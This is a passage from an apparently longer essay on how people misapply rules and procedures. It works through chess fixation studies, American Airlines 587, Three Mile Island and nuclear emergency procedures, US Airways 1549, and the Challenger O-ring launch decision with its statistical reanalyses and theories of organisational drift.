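Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, examined how a familiar idea can keep people from finding a better one. They asked strong chess players to find the shortest way to win from a given position. White could force checkmate in five moves with the smothered mate, a famous pattern in which the defender's own pieces hem in the king. A less familiar checkmate took three moves.

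Chess players who had found the smothered mate said they were looking for a shorter win, but eye tracking showed that they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the smothered mate. When the researchers altered the position so that the smothered mate no longer worked, comparable players found the three-move win. Lack of skill alone therefore doesn't explain why the first group missed it.

In Reason's account, a rule competes only if its condition matches what the person has noticed. The players' results suggest that a familiar solution can also affect what the person notices. Once they had one in mind, it affected where they looked next, so they were less likely to see information that favoured another solution. A person may therefore miss the countersign before weighing any rules. The players were also sincerely mistaken about their own search, and an engineer who says he considered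 other explanations before restarting may be mistaken in the same way.

A companion paper, *Inflexibility of experts* (2008), found that a familiar solution lowered strong players' performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker, but that the effect shrank as players got better. The best players may know both patterns well, which in Reason's terms would give the better rule some strength of its own.

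The players who missed the short win still had a won game, so in this experiment they missed an improvement but came to no harm. They also worked in a quiet room, on a fixed position whose correct answer was already known.

### American Airlines 587

On 12 November 2001, American Airlines flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, took off from New York behind a Boeing 747 and flew into its wake, the swirling air the 747 left behind. When the plane hit the wake a second time, the co-pilot, who was flying, turned the control wheel sharply and pushed the rudder pedals hard one way and then the other, several times. Within about seven seconds the tail fin broke off. All 260 people on board and five people on the ground died.

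Pilots of large jets normally control roll with the wheel, which moves panels on the wings. The rudder, a hinged panel on the tail fin, swings the nose sideways, which also makes the aircraft roll after a short delay. When the wings are close to stalling, the wheel has less effect and some rudder can help. American Airlines taught this in the Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program, a course on recovering from extreme pitch or roll angles. In one simulator exercise, the instructor told pilots they were flying behind a heavy jet. The simulator then rolled the aircraft past 90 degrees and suppressed the effect of the pilots' controls for the first part of the roll.

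In its 2004 report on the crash of Flight 587, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the co-pilot did not need the rudder to control the aircraft in the wake. It concluded that the training exercise could have given him an exaggerated idea of what a wake does to a heavy airliner, and could have led him to associate wakes with aggressive recovery. In the exercise, pilots encountered a heavy jet's wake and used the rudder to recover from an extreme roll that the control wheel could not stop. Flight 587 flew into a heavy jet's wake during an ordinary climb at about 250 knots, without the extreme roll.

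Repeated rudder reversals broke the fin. Full rudder makes the aircraft slide partly sideways through the air. If the pilot reverses the pedals during the slide, the force of the sideways airflow on the fin adds to the force from the rudder. The load reached about twice the largest load the designers expected in service. The certification rules required the fin to survive one and a half times that expected load, so it was stronger than it had to be. Many pilots believed that below a certain speed no control movement could damage an aircraft, but the certification rules did not cover a series of full reversals.

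The NTSB gave the probable cause as the loads created by the co-pilot's "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs". It found that elements of the training programme and the design of the A300-600's rudder controls contributed. To get all the available rudder, a pilot had to push the pedal about 4 inches with about 65 pounds of force at 135 knots, but only about 1.2 inches with about 32 pounds at 250 knots. No other airliner that the investigators compared had such light pedals. A pilot who meant to give a moderate push could easily get full rudder, feel the aircraft lurch and push the other way to correct it.

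That possibility limits what the case can show about rules. The training could plausibly explain the co-pilot's first use of the rudder, but his later reversals may have been reactions to movements he had caused himself. The exercise also gave a false picture of wakes, so the case is not a pure example of a sound procedure used in the wrong place.

### Whether "misapplied rule" is a label assigned in hindsight

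Investigators looking back at flight 587 know that the fin broke, so they can find the moment in the recording when a gentler response would have saved the aircraft and say that the co-pilot used the wrong rule. If the fin had held, the same pedal movements might have been judged firm handling of turbulence. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, argue that "human error" is often a judgement made afterwards with information that the person did not have.

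Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked anaesthesiologists to judge the care in cases that differed only in how they ended. The doctors consistently rated the care substandard when the outcome was bad and up to standard when it was neutral. Fischhoff (1975) asked people to estimate how likely several outcomes of an event had been. Those who knew the real outcome rated it as more likely than those who did not, even when told to ignore what they knew. In later experiments, warning people about this bias did not remove it.

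According to Woods and Cook, hindsight also leads investigators to assume that someone who showed a piece of knowledge in a test would recall it in an emergency, and that someone who had the data in front of him would see what it meant. When he did neither, investigators tend to conclude that he didn't try hard enough. Woods and Cook recommend asking what made sense to him at the time, given what he knew, what he was attending to and which goals he was balancing.

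The objection is strong against an explanation that rests only on the outcome. It has less force when somebody fixed the right rule in advance, because an answer can then be judged wrong whatever its consequences. Luchins knew before his experiment that B − A − 2C could not give 25. In a more recent laboratory study, *Characterizing the behavioural correlates of error awareness*, participants practised two rules and learned that the second applied only when the first did not. On trials that called for the first rule, about 76% of the errors came from applying the second. Both rules were correct equally often over the whole experiment, so past frequency does not obviously explain these errors. The displays for the first rule always contained an item that would have fitted the second, and participants apparently acted on that match.

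Accident investigators can look for evidence that predates the accident and so can't be influenced by hindsight. In 1997, four years before the crash of American Airlines flight 587, aircraft manufacturers and the American aviation regulator wrote to the airline to object that its training programme put too much emphasis on using the rudder to control roll. A captain also told investigators that in 1997 he had seen flight 587's co-pilot use the rudder aggressively in a wake, and that the co-pilot had insisted the programme taught him to do so. This account bears more directly on what the co-pilot believed, but it is weaker evidence because the captain gave it after the crash. Other pilots who had flown with the co-pilot had not noticed the habit.

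Investigators can also check whether other people make the same error in the same conditions. Woods and Cook describe how military investigators in the 1940s attributed a series of crashes to pilot error because other pilots flew the same aircraft safely. Fitts and Jones (1947) found that pilots misread the displays and operated the wrong controls fairly often. Most of these errors caused no accident, because the pilots caught them in time or nothing else went wrong. Fitts and Jones traced the errors to particular cockpit features. Woods and Cook add that researchers are poor at predicting when people will err but often good at predicting what kind of error it will be.

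An inquiry into the lost orders could use the same kind of evidence. The command log would show more reliably than the engineer's memory whether he looked at the disk before he restarted the machine. Earlier logs might show that his colleagues had also restarted hung databases without checking, and had been lucky. If so, the company could still lose orders the next time a database hung in the middle of a write, even if it dismissed him.

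## Written emergency procedures and events they did not foresee

After losing its orders, the company might write an emergency procedure so that the next engineer doesn't have to work out what to do in the middle of the night. Nuclear power stations and airlines have relied on such procedures for decades. The people who write them have to imagine each emergency before it happens, and a crew may later face one that differs from what the writers imagined. The crew then has to decide whether to follow the procedure, often without knowing what has gone wrong.

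### Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania used cooling water at such high pressure that it stayed liquid far above its normal boiling point. A tank of water and steam, called the pressuriser, kept the pressure steady. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *An extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979) explains that operators learned the rule that if the water level in this tank is high enough, the reactor has enough water. They also learned never to let the tank fill up, because without a cushion of steam a small change in the water's volume can make the pressure jump.

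On 28 March 1979 the normal water supply to the steam generators failed. The generators carry heat away from the reactor, so the pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve at the top of the pressuriser opened as it should. When the pressure fell again, the valve stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close had been sent, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Coolant escaped through the valve for more than two hours.

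According to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account of the first day by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, the steam generators boiled dry after about a minute and 45 seconds because the backup water lines were blocked. The reactor's coolant heated up and expanded, which raised the level in the pressuriser. At about two minutes the pressure dropped sharply, and two large pumps automatically began injecting about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The level kept rising, so the operators concluded that the reactor had plenty of water and cut the injection to less than 100 gallons a minute. Much of the core was later above the water, and the metal casing failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. If the operators had left the injection alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

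The level in the pressuriser shows how much water the whole cooling system holds only when the rest of the system is full of liquid water and the only steam is in the pressuriser. That condition no longer held. With the valve open and the pressure falling, water boiled elsewhere in the system, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser towards the opening, so the level could rise while the reactor was losing coolant. The falling pressure was evidence against overfilling, since adding too much water to a closed system raises the pressure. But the operators were dealing with more than 100 alarms, and they trusted the level.

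The rule had already misled another crew. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the injection. There was no serious damage, because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and the crew shut a backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power might well have uncovered the core. Neither the manufacturer nor the regulator warned other plants before the accident at Three Mile Island.

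The operators' written procedures were also faulty, so the operators were not simply misapplying a good rule. The procedure for a stuck-open relief valve left out the fact that coolant would keep escaping until someone shut the backup valve. The operators' training had not prepared them for two independent failures at once either.

### From naming the accident to reading the symptoms

Fuchs, Engelschall and Imlay (1981), in *Human Engineering Guidelines for Use in Preparing Emergency Operating Procedures*, assessed the emergency procedures of nine nuclear plants. They describe an operator who hears an alarm, remembers which procedure belongs to it and fetches that procedure. With *event-based* procedures, the crew must first decide what has happened, such as a broken pipe or a failed pump, and then open the instructions for that event. If they decide wrongly, they may carry out every step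 correctly for an accident that isn't happening. If two things have failed at once, there may be no right procedure to open. Fuchs and colleagues list going to the wrong procedure among operators' errors and attribute it to links stored incorrectly in the operator's memory.

After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry wrote *symptom-based* procedures, in which measurements determine what the crew does next. At set points in a procedure, the crew reads pressures, temperatures or radiation levels, and moves to another procedure if a reading meets the stated criterion. Massaiu (2016), in *Operators' Autonomous Decisions During Emergencies*, quotes the definition of diagnosis used by the Westinghouse Owners Group, which maintains the procedures for most of the world's pressurised water reactors. Under this definition, diagnosis leads the operator to the right guidance and "does not require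 identification of the cause".

Crews also monitor a short list of critical safety functions, such as removing heat from the reactor. For each function, they work through a *status tree*, a branching series of questions about plant readings. If the answers show that a function is in danger, the crew turns to a procedure for restoring it, whatever caused the problem. A *foldout page* lists further criteria that apply at every step, so the crew can react to a reading without waiting for the step that mentions it.

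*An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) describes a check that crews made when stopping emergency injection. They had to confirm that the coolant pressure was stable or rising, and if it wasn't, they went back to the procedure for a loss of coolant. At Three Mile Island the pressure had dropped sharply, so a similar check could have required the operators to keep injecting even though they believed the valve was closed.

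Operators following symptom-based procedures can still skip a step, misread a gauge or turn the wrong control. The procedures also depend on a symptom being present when the crew checks for it. In March 1993 a tube broke in a steam generator at Palo Verde, a nuclear plant in Arizona, and let radioactive water through. The crew twice reached a step for checking the radiation alarm, and both times the alarm was off. Massaiu reports that their training in strict compliance discouraged them from repeating the check. They eventually worked out for themselves that a tube had broken, and deliberately entered a procedure for restoring a safety function. This gave them another chance to diagnose the leak, which the radiation monitors were showing by then.

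### Thirty-eight simulated emergencies

Roth and colleagues studied whether crews following symptom-based procedures still had to understand what was happening. They ran two versions of each of two emergencies on the training simulators of two plants, with up to 11 crews from each plant, for a total of 38 cases. They videotaped the crews and looked for anything people said or did that no step in the procedures called for.

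In the first emergency, reactor coolant leaked into the residual heat removal system, the low-pressure pipework that cools the reactor after shutdown. At one plant, the crews reached a step for identifying and isolating the leak, but it included no instructions for doing so. An alarm from the leaking system had sounded just before the reactor shut down, and five of the 11 crews noticed it. All five then checked that system's readings, and four identified the problem early. Of the six crews that missed the alarm, five also missed the abnormal readings on the control board. The main abnormal reading, high pressure, disappeared when the pipe burst. Identifying the leak late could matter in a real accident, because nobody can isolate it after the burst.

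The other plant had a procedure for this kind of leak, but eight of the nine crews could not reach it by following the rules. The step that led to it depended on radiation in a neighbouring building. Six crews got to that step before a tank in the building had overflowed and released any radiation, and the rules gave them no grounds for going back later. The other two had been sent to a different procedure before they reached the step.

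These crews did fairly well without the right procedure. All nine eventually noticed the abnormal readings in the leaking system. Five had realised early that this was no ordinary leak, because radiation and humidity inside the reactor building were lower than they expected with the pressuriser's level and pressure falling so fast. Three crews looked up the leak procedure for guidance, although no step had directed them to it.

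In the second emergency, the plant lost the water supply to its steam generators and a relief valve on the pressuriser leaked, as at Three Mile Island. At one plant, a written caution let the crews start emergency injection if conditions "degraded". Most crews did not realise they had this choice and waited until a reading crossed a definite limit.

At the other plant, the crews restored the water supply and then returned, as the rules required, to the instructions for an ordinary shutdown. One step was to close the valves they had just opened to get the water flowing, and all eight crews that reached this step skipped it. According to the background documents for the procedures, such conflicts could arise and were left to the operators' judgement.

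A later step required emergency injection if the coolant pressure was below 1,830 pounds per square inch. Seven crews reached it with the pressure below the limit, and all seven decided not to inject, believing that the pressure had dropped only because the coolant had cooled and shrunk. Five were right. The other two were wrong, because the valve was still leaking and the reactor needed the water. One of those two started injection later, when another reading crossed a limit on the foldout page. In the same scenario, another crew, whose reactor had no leak, followed a foldout instruction that did not suit its situation. It started injection as soon as the water level fell below the limit, which risked delaying the recovery or losing the water supply again.

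About 10% of crews failed to identify the problem, including at least one crew in every version of the emergencies. Roth and colleagues point out that the plant stayed safe even then, because the procedures would eventually have led these crews to protect the core. The researchers had chosen emergencies that would strain the procedures, so the results do not show how often crews need to go beyond them. They also relied on what people said aloud, and may have missed some silent reasoning.

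### Whether operators' own initiatives help

Massaiu reviews three studies at a full-scale reactor simulator in Halden, Norway. In the first, 14 Swedish crews faced several emergencies, including one modelled on Palo Verde in which a steam generator tube broke but the radiation alarms did not indicate it. Nine crews departed from the written path to reach the right procedure. In the difficult versions of the emergencies, most crews that took this kind of initiative succeeded, while those that followed the text exactly usually ran out of time.

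Many in the industry attributed this to a relaxed Swedish attitude to procedures, so a second study tested five crews from three American plants, where the rules on compliance are stricter. The researchers designed the scenarios so that literal compliance would fail at critical points, and the stricter crews struggled there as expected. They also did worse in ways the researchers had not planned. One crew sent staff to measure radiation in sampling pipes but didn't open the valves that would let water into them, because it was waiting for a condition in the procedure to be met. It then forgot about the valves and missed a chance to correct its diagnosis. In another scenario, two crews that kept strictly to the text spent 118 and 137 minutes cooling the reactor with high-pressure injection, compared with 57 to 96 minutes for the other three. Both also cooled it too much, which put the reactor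 vessel at risk.

These comparisons do not show that strict compliance caused the poor results. Massaiu notes that less proficient crews often follow procedures mechanically when a situation overwhelms them, so the strict crews may have been strict partly because they were already in trouble. With only five crews, it is hard to separate the two explanations.

The third study, with six Swedish crews, gives the best estimate of how often initiatives help, because the researchers counted every intentional action that the current step did not direct. About 60% had good consequences for the plant. If the other 40% all did harm, initiatives would still do more good than harm on average as long as the typical harm was less than one and a half times the typical benefit. In a nuclear plant the worst harm could be far greater than that, so a 60% success rate is not enough to justify improvising.

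Crews that took more initiatives did not perform better or worse overall, but crews whose initiatives succeeded more often tended to perform better. Simply encouraging operators to depart from the written procedures more often would therefore probably not help. The study attributed the bad decisions to gaps in engineering knowledge and unfamiliarity with how the plant behaves in unusual accidents.

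Crews can also recognise that they need a wider view and still fail to get one. Massaiu (2018), in *Naturalistic decision making in process control*, calls it *persistent narrowing* when crews begin to discuss what is going on and then fall back on following the steps literally. In an analysis of 74 decisions by four crews, nearly all moves to a wrong procedure happened in this state, at points where the written guidance was loose. The researchers picked the four crews that had the most difficulty, so the pattern may be weaker among others.

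### US Airways 1549

On 15 January 2009 an Airbus A320 flew into a flock of birds soon after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. The pilots landed the plane on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board got out, five of them with serious injuries (NTSB, 2010).

The captain of Flight 1549 had the first officer turn to the checklist for dual engine failure. Airbus had written it for failures above 20,000 feet, and told NTSB investigators that such a failure was most likely at high altitude because an aircraft spends most of its flight there. Flight 1549 never got above about 3,060 feet. The FAA's account of the accident, *Airbus SAS A320-214*, adds that both pilots knew they were flying too slowly for the best chance of restarting the engines and were too low to gain the speed by diving.

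Flight 1549 met the checklist's entry condition, a loss of thrust in both engines. But a crew also needed enough height to work through the list and engines that a restart could help, and this crew had neither. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight the engines, but according to the NTSB they had never stopped burning fuel, so relighting them could not repair the damage. The pilots had no way of knowing this, and the NTSB considered it unreasonable to expect pilots to diagnose complex engine problems in such an emergency.

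The crew completed about a third of the checklist. But immediately after the bird strike, the captain had started the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that supplies electricity. The NTSB concluded that the crew would not have reached this step if they had followed the written order. The unit kept the aircraft's electrical power on and preserved the computer protections that help prevent a stall.

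The crew's use of the checklist was still reasonable. The NTSB found that it was the most applicable one they had and that airline procedures called for it. The fault was in the order of the checklist, which put an urgent and generally useful action after time-consuming steps. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers write a checklist for losing both engines at low altitude. It also asked for design guidelines on how to order critical items and give crews a way out of a checklist that doesn't fit their situation.

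### Compliance and trained adaptation

If the captain's early start of the power unit had caused a new problem, an investigator might have criticised him for ignoring the written order. Dekker calls this a *double bind*, because people can be blamed either for failing to adapt or for adapting badly. In his main case, the crash near Halifax, he argues that the pilots' training had not necessarily prepared them to judge how much time they had to change their plans, or whether they could land without dumping fuel. He takes his account of the disagreement between the captain and the co-pilot, who wanted a fast descent, from a newspaper article, which is weak evidence of what each pilot was thinking.

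Starting a power unit early is much less risky than redirecting a flight, because it takes little time and the crew can carry on with the checklist afterwards. The success on the Hudson is therefore good evidence for letting crews bring forward a quick and harmless step, but it provides little evidence about larger deviations from procedure, such as the one the co-pilot proposed at Halifax.

People who favour strict compliance can point to accident records. Dekker cites a study for an aircraft manufacturer that named pilots' deviation from basic procedures as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. He objects that people often deviate before safe outcomes too, so a count of accidents alone can't show that deviating is dangerous. Researchers would also need to know how often pilots deviate on flights that end safely.

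The results from Roth and colleagues support compliance more strongly. In all their scenarios, a crew that followed the procedures by rote would eventually have prevented severe core damage, although the plant would have deteriorated considerably first. Someone who only wants to protect the core could reasonably accept that deterioration to avoid the errors crews can make when they trust their own diagnosis. Roth and colleagues prefer to rely on operators' understanding, because a deteriorating plant leaves less margin if something else fails, but they acknowledge that their results do not settle the matter.

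Procedure writers can also close gaps as they discover them. Fuchs and colleagues wanted plants to turn each new contingency into a written procedure, so that operators would hardly ever face a novel situation. By the time Roth and colleagues published their study, the industry's guidelines had added a direct route to the leak procedure, which one plant's version had lacked. But the crews at the other plant had such a route and missed it because of when the radiation appeared. Procedure writers would struggle to cover every order in which symptoms might arise, and workers may not use longer manuals. For *Investigating written procedures in process safety*, Sasangohar, Peres and colleagues (2018) interviewed 72 workers at refineries, chemical plants and other high-risk sites, and found that outdated procedures and information overload were among the reasons workers did not use the written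 text.

The two steps that crews skipped after restoring the water supply suggest that their judgement is more reliable about what a step would do than about what caused a reading. All eight crews were right to leave the valves open, because they had opened them minutes earlier and knew what closing them would do. Seven crews decided not to inject because of what they believed was causing the low pressure, and two of them were wrong. These numbers are small, but they fit the original reason for symptom-based procedures, which was to stop the response from depending on a diagnosis. A crew has a strong case for skipping a step when it would plainly undo something they have just done on purpose. When they want to skip a step because they think they know the cause of a reading, they should look for a second measurement that would show if they were wrong.

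Teaching crews to make such judgements is difficult. Massaiu reports that simulator training concentrates on roughly the first hour of an emergency, when the written guidance is detailed, whereas the difficult decisions tend to come later. After Three Mile Island, American plants added a shift technical advisor to each crew to provide engineering knowledge and an independent view, but the advisors have often ended up helping the crew comply with the procedures. Dekker suggests training pilots in which tasks to drop first when they are overloaded, but says it is still unclear how to teach people to adapt well. Neither he nor Massaiu reports a trial comparing crews with and without such training.

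## How repeated success widens the use of a procedure

A crew seldom faces the same decision twice in an emergency, but in routine work people can depart a little from a procedure, see no harm, and go a little further next time. Suppose the company restarts its order database at four in the morning, when almost nobody is shopping. No orders go missing, so the staff also restart it at midnight, then in the evening, and finally at noon. They judge each restart by how little it differs from the last one, and nobody compares restarting the database at noon with restarting the web servers the instruction was written for.

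Each harmless outcome becomes the grounds for the next step, which creates a feedback loop. A single harmless outcome is weak evidence, because even a risky action usually goes well and because the outcome comes from conditions already tried. If the risk of losing an order is 1% at the first step and doubles with each further step, the company has a 72% chance of completing five steps without a loss. If it does, the staff begin the sixth step with a perfect record and a 32% risk of losing an order.

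### O-ring damage before Challenger

Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters for NASA in segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary that served as its backup, sealed each *field joint* between segments. The 1986 Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident says that neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings. On the second flight, in 1981, gas eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. The shuttle landed safely, and the review before the next flight did not cover the damage.

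After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. A ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in a laboratory test, so NASA accepted the possibility of erosion and kept flying with a margin of about 5%. In April 1985, a primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches. Thiokol had assumed in its calculation that the primary ring would seal, but this one never did, and gas damaged the backup ring too. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, later suggested that the failed prediction should have cast doubt on the analysis of the field joints as well.

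Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, responded by imposing a *launch constraint*, which required the problem to be resolved or explained before each flight. He then waived it for every flight that followed. NASA's tracking system made this easier because it followed up only anomalies outside the experience of earlier flights. Once a shuttle had returned safely with a certain kind of damage, that kind of damage was no longer followed up. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, called the decision making "a kind of Russian roulette".

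One attempted remedy also caused damage. Before launch, technicians checked the rings by pumping air into the joint, and they raised the pressure so that the putty shielding the rings could not hide a leak. The air blew holes in the putty, and hot gas could later jet through them. As the pressure for nozzle joints rose from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Thiokol and NASA knew about this side effect and accepted it.

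### The night before the launch

In January 1985, the shuttle made its coldest launch so far, with the O-rings at 53 °F. Soot got past primary rings in two field joints. Thiokol told NASA that cold had made such leaks more likely, but called the condition acceptable. The forecast for Challenger's launch on 28 January 1986 was about 26 °F.

The evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching with the rings below 53 °F. According to the Presidential Commission, Mulloy objected that no launch rule covered joint temperature and that the existing rules had worked for 24 flights. Someone else pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75 °F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had inspected the hardware and considered the cold flight's leak much worse, but he could not quantify the risk. Thiokol's vice president of engineering later testified that Thiokol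 had ended up trying to prove the motor would fail, when it normally had to show that the motor was ready. Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice over the objections of Boisjoly and a colleague. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

Mulloy had some evidence for doubting that the system needed to be as warm as the 53 °F limit, which was only the coldest temperature tried. In two tests at 30 °F, a ring had sealed under gas pressure, although in a test device and not in a real joint. Thiokol had also fired motors on the ground at 40, 45 and 49 °F without damaging the rings. But those motors lay on their sides, and workers had smoothed the putty before the firings, which they did not do for a flight.

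The motor was supposed to be qualified from 40 to 90 °F. Mulloy took this range to mean the average temperature of the propellant, which was about 55 °F that night. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, replied that so much propellant would cool by only a few degrees even after hours at 100 below zero. Under Mulloy's interpretation, the limit gave the O-rings almost no protection from a cold night, and the joint was at 31 °F by launch time.

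### The flights without damage

Seven earlier flights had damage to their field joints, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75 °F. That evening, the managers compared only these flights, whose temperatures show no obvious pattern. To see the effect of cold, they needed the share of all flights that had damage at each temperature. All four flights at 63 °F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66 °F or above. Another of those 20 could not be inspected because its boosters were lost at sea.

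Of the 23 flights with recovered boosters, seven had damage, including the four coldest. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four would be among the damaged flights is 35/8,855, or about 0.4%. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the cutoff between cold and warmer flights was chosen after looking at the data. The higher leak-check pressure might also explain the damage, since all four cold flights had it. But among the 15 flights with that pressure in the field joints, damage occurred on all four cold flights and only two of the 11 warmer ones. The corresponding chance is about 1%.

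The pattern is much weaker if nozzle joints are included. Ten of the 19 warmer flights with recovered boosters then had damage or signs of heating, and the probability of seeing such a pattern by chance rises to about 11%. To see the pattern clearly, an analyst therefore had to include the undamaged flights and separate the two kinds of joint. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reports the statistician Edward Tufte's view that the full data would probably have changed the decision, but adds that it is unclear how much of the data anyone had compiled by then.

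Mulloy's 24 successful flights were weaker evidence than they seemed. By the rule of three, they give a 95% upper bound of about 12% on the chance of losing a shuttle, or roughly one flight in eight. That bound assumes that the next launch resembles the earlier ones. Using only the four flights at 63 °F or below, the exact calculation gives a bound of 53%. No shuttle had launched near 30 °F, so the 24 flights set no bound on the risk at that temperature.

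### Fitting a curve below the coldest flight

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, asked what the earlier flights could have predicted. The University of Waterloo reprints the introduction as a lesson in the danger of judging a trend from part of the data. They used *logistic regression*, which fits an S-shaped curve to the probability of an event. In a version from *Introducing Monte Carlo Methods with R Solutions to Odd-Numbered Exercises* (2010), the chance *p* of O-ring damage on a flight at *T* degrees Fahrenheit is

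ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = 15.04 − 0.232*T*

This gives a 2% chance of damage at 81 °F, 49% at 65 °F, 94% at 53 °F and 99.96% at 31 °F. Seven earlier flights had been damaged without disaster, so Dalal and his co-authors also estimated the chance that a field joint would fail catastrophically. They put it at 13% or more at 31 °F, and at 2% or more if NASA had waited until it was 60 °F.

In *Problems in Extrapolation Illustrated with Space Shuttle O-Ring Data*, a 1991 exchange with Hoadley and Dalal, the statistician Michael Lavine objected that a fitted curve cannot by itself justify extrapolation below the observed temperatures. Two curves can agree closely between 53 and 81 °F and diverge below that, so choosing between them requires an assumption that the flights could not test. In *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008) criticize logistic regression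 and related models on similar grounds. They instead use expert judgement about how strongly cold affects the rings, and calculate a separate probability for each strength.

Other reanalyses show how much the estimated chance of O-ring failure depends on assumptions. *Synthetic Priors* (2026) puts it at 87.3% or 98.8% at 31 °F, depending on what the analyst believes before seeing the data. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, argues that analysts usually pick one form of model and treat it as correct, which makes them overconfident. *A conservation law for posterior predictive variance* (2024) recounts that when he allowed for several forms, the interval for the chance of O-ring failure ran from 33% to 100%. Even an average over models can mislead if they all miss something. Draper describes ten forecasts of the 1986 oil price that together implied a range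 of about $27 to $51 a barrel, when the actual price was about $13.

Lavine's objection weakens the 13% figure more than it weakens the case for delay. To justify waiting, the managers needed only to believe that greater cold would not make the joints safer, and they had physical evidence for that. When a joint opened at ignition, a backup ring had well under a second to respond. In 1985, Thiokol simulated this opening by squeezing O-rings between metal plates and then moving the plates apart. At 100 °F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75 °F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 °F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

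These tests could not supply a failure rate either. They measured how well a ring sprang back by itself, but gas pressure also pushes the ring into place in a motor, and most flights near 75 °F had no field-joint damage. The tests did give a reason to expect the cold to make sealing harder, and an engineer could have given that reason without fitting a curve.

### Three accounts of drift

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), calls the process *normalisation of deviance*. In her account, engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's rules. Each time they found a new kind of damage, they ran tests and calculations, judged the risk acceptable, and used that judgement as the baseline for the next flight. Her theory predicts that each step will look justified to the people taking it, even though the whole sequence might alarm an outsider.

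NASA's file of limits, tests and signed reviews fits this explanation well. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 also fits, because NASA had accepted strikes by falling foam for years. But not everyone at Thiokol came to see the damage as normal. Boisjoly warned his managers in July 1985 that a failed field joint could kill people, and another engineer told colleagues that the company should stop shipping motors.

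Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) describes how a new practice can develop without anyone having to approve it. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The written plan had fighters entering the no-fly zone first each day, but the helicopters routinely went in earlier. They were also using a different radio frequency and identification code from the fighters. Controllers in a radar aircraft were supposed to track both, but they did not warn the fighter pilots, who mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones.

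Snook calls this *practical drift*, the gradual movement of local practice away from written procedure. Each group adapts the rules to its own work, which causes no trouble while the groups have little to do with each other. He predicts failure when they suddenly depend on each other and each assumes the others still follow the original rules. His evidence is detailed but comes mainly from one accident.

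Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, tried to explain the direction of drift. He pictured an organisation's possible ways of working as a space bounded by bankruptcy, an unbearable workload and accidents. Managers push to cut costs and workers look for easier ways to work, so practice tends to migrate towards the accident boundary, which may be hard to see until someone crosses it. In his model, heavier pressure speeds up this migration. According to Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, Rasmussen also held that people never follow rules to the letter, so finding a broken rule after an accident does little to explain the accident.

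*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned Rasmussen's description into a computer simulation and reproduced the drift. This shows that the pressures he described are enough to produce it, but not how often they do so in real organisations. Challenger fits his model only partly. Mulloy worried that a 53 °F limit might delay the launch until April, which is the kind of pressure the model describes. The higher leak-check pressure does not fit, because it was meant to make the joints safer, although it also increased the damage.

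An auditor who compared daily practice with the manual might have caught the helicopters' early flights. The same audit could easily have passed NASA, because its limits on acceptable damage had changed along with its practice. The auditor would have had to compare the current limits with the original ones to notice the change. An auditor using Rasmussen's model would examine budgets and deadlines, even before anyone had changed a rule.

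Vaughan and Snook both worked backwards from disasters, so their cases cannot show how often drift ends badly.

### Telling learning from drift

Engineers constantly extend procedures to new conditions, and most extensions work. A dangerous extension can look the same beforehand as a sound one, when both follow a good record and involve only a small change. The outcome isn't a reliable way to tell them apart either. If the chance of disaster at 31 °F had been 13%, Challenger would probably have survived, and NASA might have counted the flight as evidence that launching in the cold was safe.

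A better test is whether people say beforehand what result would make them stop, and then stop when it occurs. Thiokol's prediction that erosion would not exceed 0.090 inches could have set such a limit. When a nozzle ring lost 0.171 inches, NASA attributed the loss to a faulty leak check and kept flying. The explanation may have been right about that ring, but the prediction had failed, and the Commission found that neither organisation fully understood how the joints sealed. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* proposes a way to choose such warning thresholds. People stop work over harmless signals if the thresholds are too sensitive, and get the warning too late if they are too loose.

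The evidence for a step should also come from tests of the condition that the step changes. Thiokol's laboratory tests showed that O-rings still sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of them, but the tests were at ordinary temperatures, so they provided little evidence about cold rubber. A useful test for the launch would have used a cold joint with its putty laid as it was for flight. Boisjoly and a colleague had been trying since October to get more data on how rings behaved in the cold.

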